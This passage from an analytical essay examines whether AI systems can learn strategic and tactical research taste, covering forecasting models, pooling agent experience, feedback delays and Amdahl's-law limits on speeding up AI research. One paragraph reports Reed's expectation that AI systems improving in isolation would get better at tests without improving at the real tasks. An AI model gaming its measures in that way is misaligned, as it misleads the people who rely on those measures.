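The precedents are a good reason not to assume that AI can't learn a skill just because it seems subtle. But the internet is full of jokes and people's reactions to them, and anyone can check an explanation of a joke in a minute, while strategic taste has no such supply of examples. Anthropic's suggestion therefore depends on developers having, or being able to make easily, the data that taste requires. That condition seems to be met for judging finished papers, where citations and journal tiers have worked as labels, but this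 is much less certain for choosing projects.

Anthropic also described a rival scenario, in which more data and computing power can't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, the design behind all current leading models. The company considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure, including vaguer ones such as code quality, has improved along the same curve. But choosing problems is among the hardest abilities to measure, and Anthropic concedes it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can teach that skill.

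The human case slightly supports the rival scenario. Physicists' Q stayed roughly flat as they published more, so more experience of the same kind doesn't seem to turn a competent scientist into a great one. But Q reflects both choice and execution, and a model's training data could be far more varied than one physicist's career.

By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that Claude would discover "compute multipliers entirely by itself", according to a transcript published by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. A compute multiplier is an improvement that lets a company train an equally good model with less computing. A company that is selling shares has a reason to sound confident. Finding multipliers also doesn't require strategic taste, because the computing needed to reach a given performance is a clear score that an agent can try to improve without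 deciding which problems matter.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Over half of the intern's successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Since that researcher would also work under human supervision, OpenAI could meet the 2028 goal while people continued to choose the projects.

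### Taste as a number

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo and his colleagues use for their forecasts, represents taste as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. The multiplier is 1 for the median researcher at a leading AI company and, in the original version, 3.7 for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. These researchers are about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. The model applies the same rule to AI systems, up to a limit, and their taste rises as the computing power and efficiency behind their training grow. Many of the model's figures are intuitive guesses, and those for taste rest partly on a survey of 12 people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters raised the 99.9th-percentile multiplier from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI taste improves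 from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, because of a new evaluation by P-Zero Research.

The model thus assumes that taste grows with general ability. If strategic taste depends on mentors or slow outcomes, it could lag far behind general ability, and neither the survey nor the evaluation would reveal this. The survey covered how much researchers differ but not how they came to differ. The evaluation used problems with verifiable answers, which mostly test tactical taste, while the multiplier also covers the choice of research directions. The rule is also hard to check outside the human range. Using the original figures, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment, before any limit is applied.

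### Four routes to better choices

A machine could learn to choose better experiments in at least four ways, and the human case supports some of them more than others.

| Route | What it requires | Support from the human case |
|---|---|---|
| Far more experience | Agents that run many more experiments than any person | Strong for tactical taste, which people practise on thousands of results |
| Superhuman efficiency | Learning more from each result than people do | Weak, since people show only that human efficiency is possible |
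| Long deliberation | A great deal of reasoning on top of weak taste | Weak, since discussion barely improved experts' agreement about proposals |
| Existing records | Research logs and interviews with experienced researchers | Strongest for strategic taste, since people learn from mentors, colleagues and papers |

Deliberation has limits because reasoning can only use information that the reasoner already has. Even a machine that reasoned better than anyone and knew everything people have written couldn't be sure how an untested training method would behave on a large model without running an experiment. To pick the right experiment, it would need a sense of which ones tend to be informative, and that comes from earlier experiments in the same field. Curiosity and an open mind help in any field, but people didn't evolve an instinct for which tests reveal the most about a neural network.

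The evidence from AI models is mixed. Longer reasoning brought Fable 5 closer to safety researchers' preferences, but it didn't help the two models that Pan and colleagues tested with it.

Existing records are the closest substitute a machine has for a mentor, but they leave out tacit knowledge, as the written accounts of the TEA laser did. Interviews could recover some of that knowledge.

Research taste also goes out of date as a field changes. If the lessons in a company's logs lost a fifth of their value each year, only about a third of that value would remain after five years. An AI system that began with everyone's records would therefore still need new experience, either its own or other people's.

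### The case that feedback will stay slow

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems can't become good at most tasks without practice, and that the data they would need for practice doesn't exist. Greater sample efficiency can't fix this, because even a learner that gets a thousand times as much from each example learns nothing without examples. For most tasks, models have only descriptions and advice, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Simulations don't help either if only real customers can show whether a product is good. Reed expects AI systems that improve in isolation to get better at tests without getting better at the real tasks. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

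Reed mainly argues against the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce superhuman ability in every other field. The argument doesn't apply to coding, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. It also largely doesn't apply to machine learning experiments, since agents can run them and record every step. It applies better to strategic taste, because papers are a kind of commentary on research, and a project's value often depends on whether other people adopt the result, which no simulation can reliably predict.

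Sources closer to everyday research describe the same gap. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, calls taste the main bottleneck and points out that developers can't replay the history of technology in a training environment so a model can practise choosing ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports early evidence that agents can do the engineering but struggle with other critical parts of research. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* recommends combining people and AI for now to shorten researchers' feedback loops.

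A common reply to the sceptics is that AI copies can pool their experience in a way people can't. Researchers hear about colleagues' failures informally, if at all, and forget most of the details. An agent can read another agent's complete log, and a developer can train the next model on all the logs at once, so that every copy starts with what the others learned. This reply depends on the assumption that enough agents working together will produce plenty of useful outcomes to learn from, whereas the sceptics expect such outcomes to stay scarce.

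### A thousand agents with thirty projects each

If 1,000 agents each completed 30 projects and shared every result, they would have 30,000 outcomes. If 30% of outcomes are misleading, identifying one rule among a billion takes at least 253 outcomes, so the agents could in principle pass that minimum after one project each.

In the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, one agent's share of the work took about 89 hours and cost about $2,000. At that price, 30,000 projects would cost $60 million. If 1,000 agents each did 30 projects one after another, they would finish in about 111 days.

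Those were small experiments. If each project instead needed 10,000 hours of GPU time (an illustrative figure), the agents would need 300 million hours in total, or about 34,000 GPUs running for a year.

The wait depends on what counts as an outcome. The six months in the table is a guess, and the 28 months comes from the earlier estimates for conference decisions and citations.

| How the agents learn the outcome | Wait for each outcome | Time for 30 projects in sequence |
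|---|---|---|
| An automatic score | 89 hours | 111 days |
| Success in the company's next large model | 6 months | 15 years |
| Informative citations | 28 months | 70 years |

The agents could avoid the longer waits by starting all 30,000 projects at once. If they measured success by citations, they would have every result after about 28 months, but would have chosen every project before learning from any. Pooling makes each round of projects more informative without making it shorter. Thirty thousand extra papers would also compete for the same readers, which could make citations a worse signal.

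A company that judges ideas by whether they improve its own models doesn't have to wait for citations, but it does have to train the models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists long training runs among the possible limits on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasters recently added retraining time to their model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this made very fast acceleration less likely. A large training run may also combine dozens of new ideas, and the agents would then have to work out which ones helped.

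Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas, so their projects provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If any two of n projects have results with a correlation of ρ, they estimate an average success rate about as well as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent projects would. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 projects are worth only about ten. Developers can reduce the correlation by giving agents different directions, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did.

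Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that makes a similar point. In it, an agent is like a robot that picks all the apples it can reach, so a second robot of the same height finds few more. They estimate that an agent in March 2026 could find improvements to a leading algorithm worth about a week of skilled human work, but that running it twice didn't produce two weeks' worth.

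Agents also have to find the lessons relevant to their own work. In preliminary tests, Wen, Qiu and colleagues got better results when each agent had a local copy of everyone's findings than when agents had to search a database. Agents with a local copy could come across results they wouldn't have known to look for, as people do when they read widely.

Pooling therefore addresses the shortage of outcomes well when projects are short and a computer can score them, but much less well when a project's value takes years to appear.

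### Does incremental progress need taste?

Perhaps AI research can advance quickly without much strategic taste. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It says Claude is already good at this work. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* likewise suggests that ideas and taste may not matter much for automated research as a whole.

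If people spent 5% of their research time setting directions and AI made the other 95% ten times as fast, the same work would take 0.05 + 0.95/10 = 0.145 of the original time, so research would be about seven times as fast. Even if the other 95% took no time, research would be only 20 times as fast. This limit follows from Amdahl's law.

The calculation assumes that people choose just as well when they have seven times as much work to direct. Anthropic reports that its employees already have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. When agents make ideas easier to produce, choosing among them becomes a larger part of the work.

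Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large enough volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. That depends on how much each test costs. If one idea in 100 works, an agent has to test 298 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. A researcher whose taste raises the success rate to one in ten needs to test only 29. This saves about $27,000 if each test costs $100, which hardly matters to a large company, but $269 million if each test costs $1 million.

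The tests also have to be accurate. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 ideas with a success rate of one in 100, about 59 will pass, but only 16% of those will work. If the success rate is one in ten, 68% of the ideas that pass will work. Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended.

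Computing power limits volume too. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, the essay that presents TastyBench, cites an earlier forecast that limits on hardware and speed would soon cause sharply diminishing returns in research without better choice of experiments. A company that can run only 100 large experiments a year will get more results from better taste, but not from more agents. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as others disappear.

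Incremental work therefore still needs taste, but mostly tactical taste, which agents can practise using many quick results. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, AI research could speed up a great deal before any machine learns strategic taste.

However, Anthropic doesn't measure how much of AI's progress depended on the rare large ideas. Much of the incremental work since 2017 has improved the transformer, so it depended on one early choice of direction. Few people, if any, could have learned to recognise large ideas from project outcomes, because the whole field has produced only a handful.
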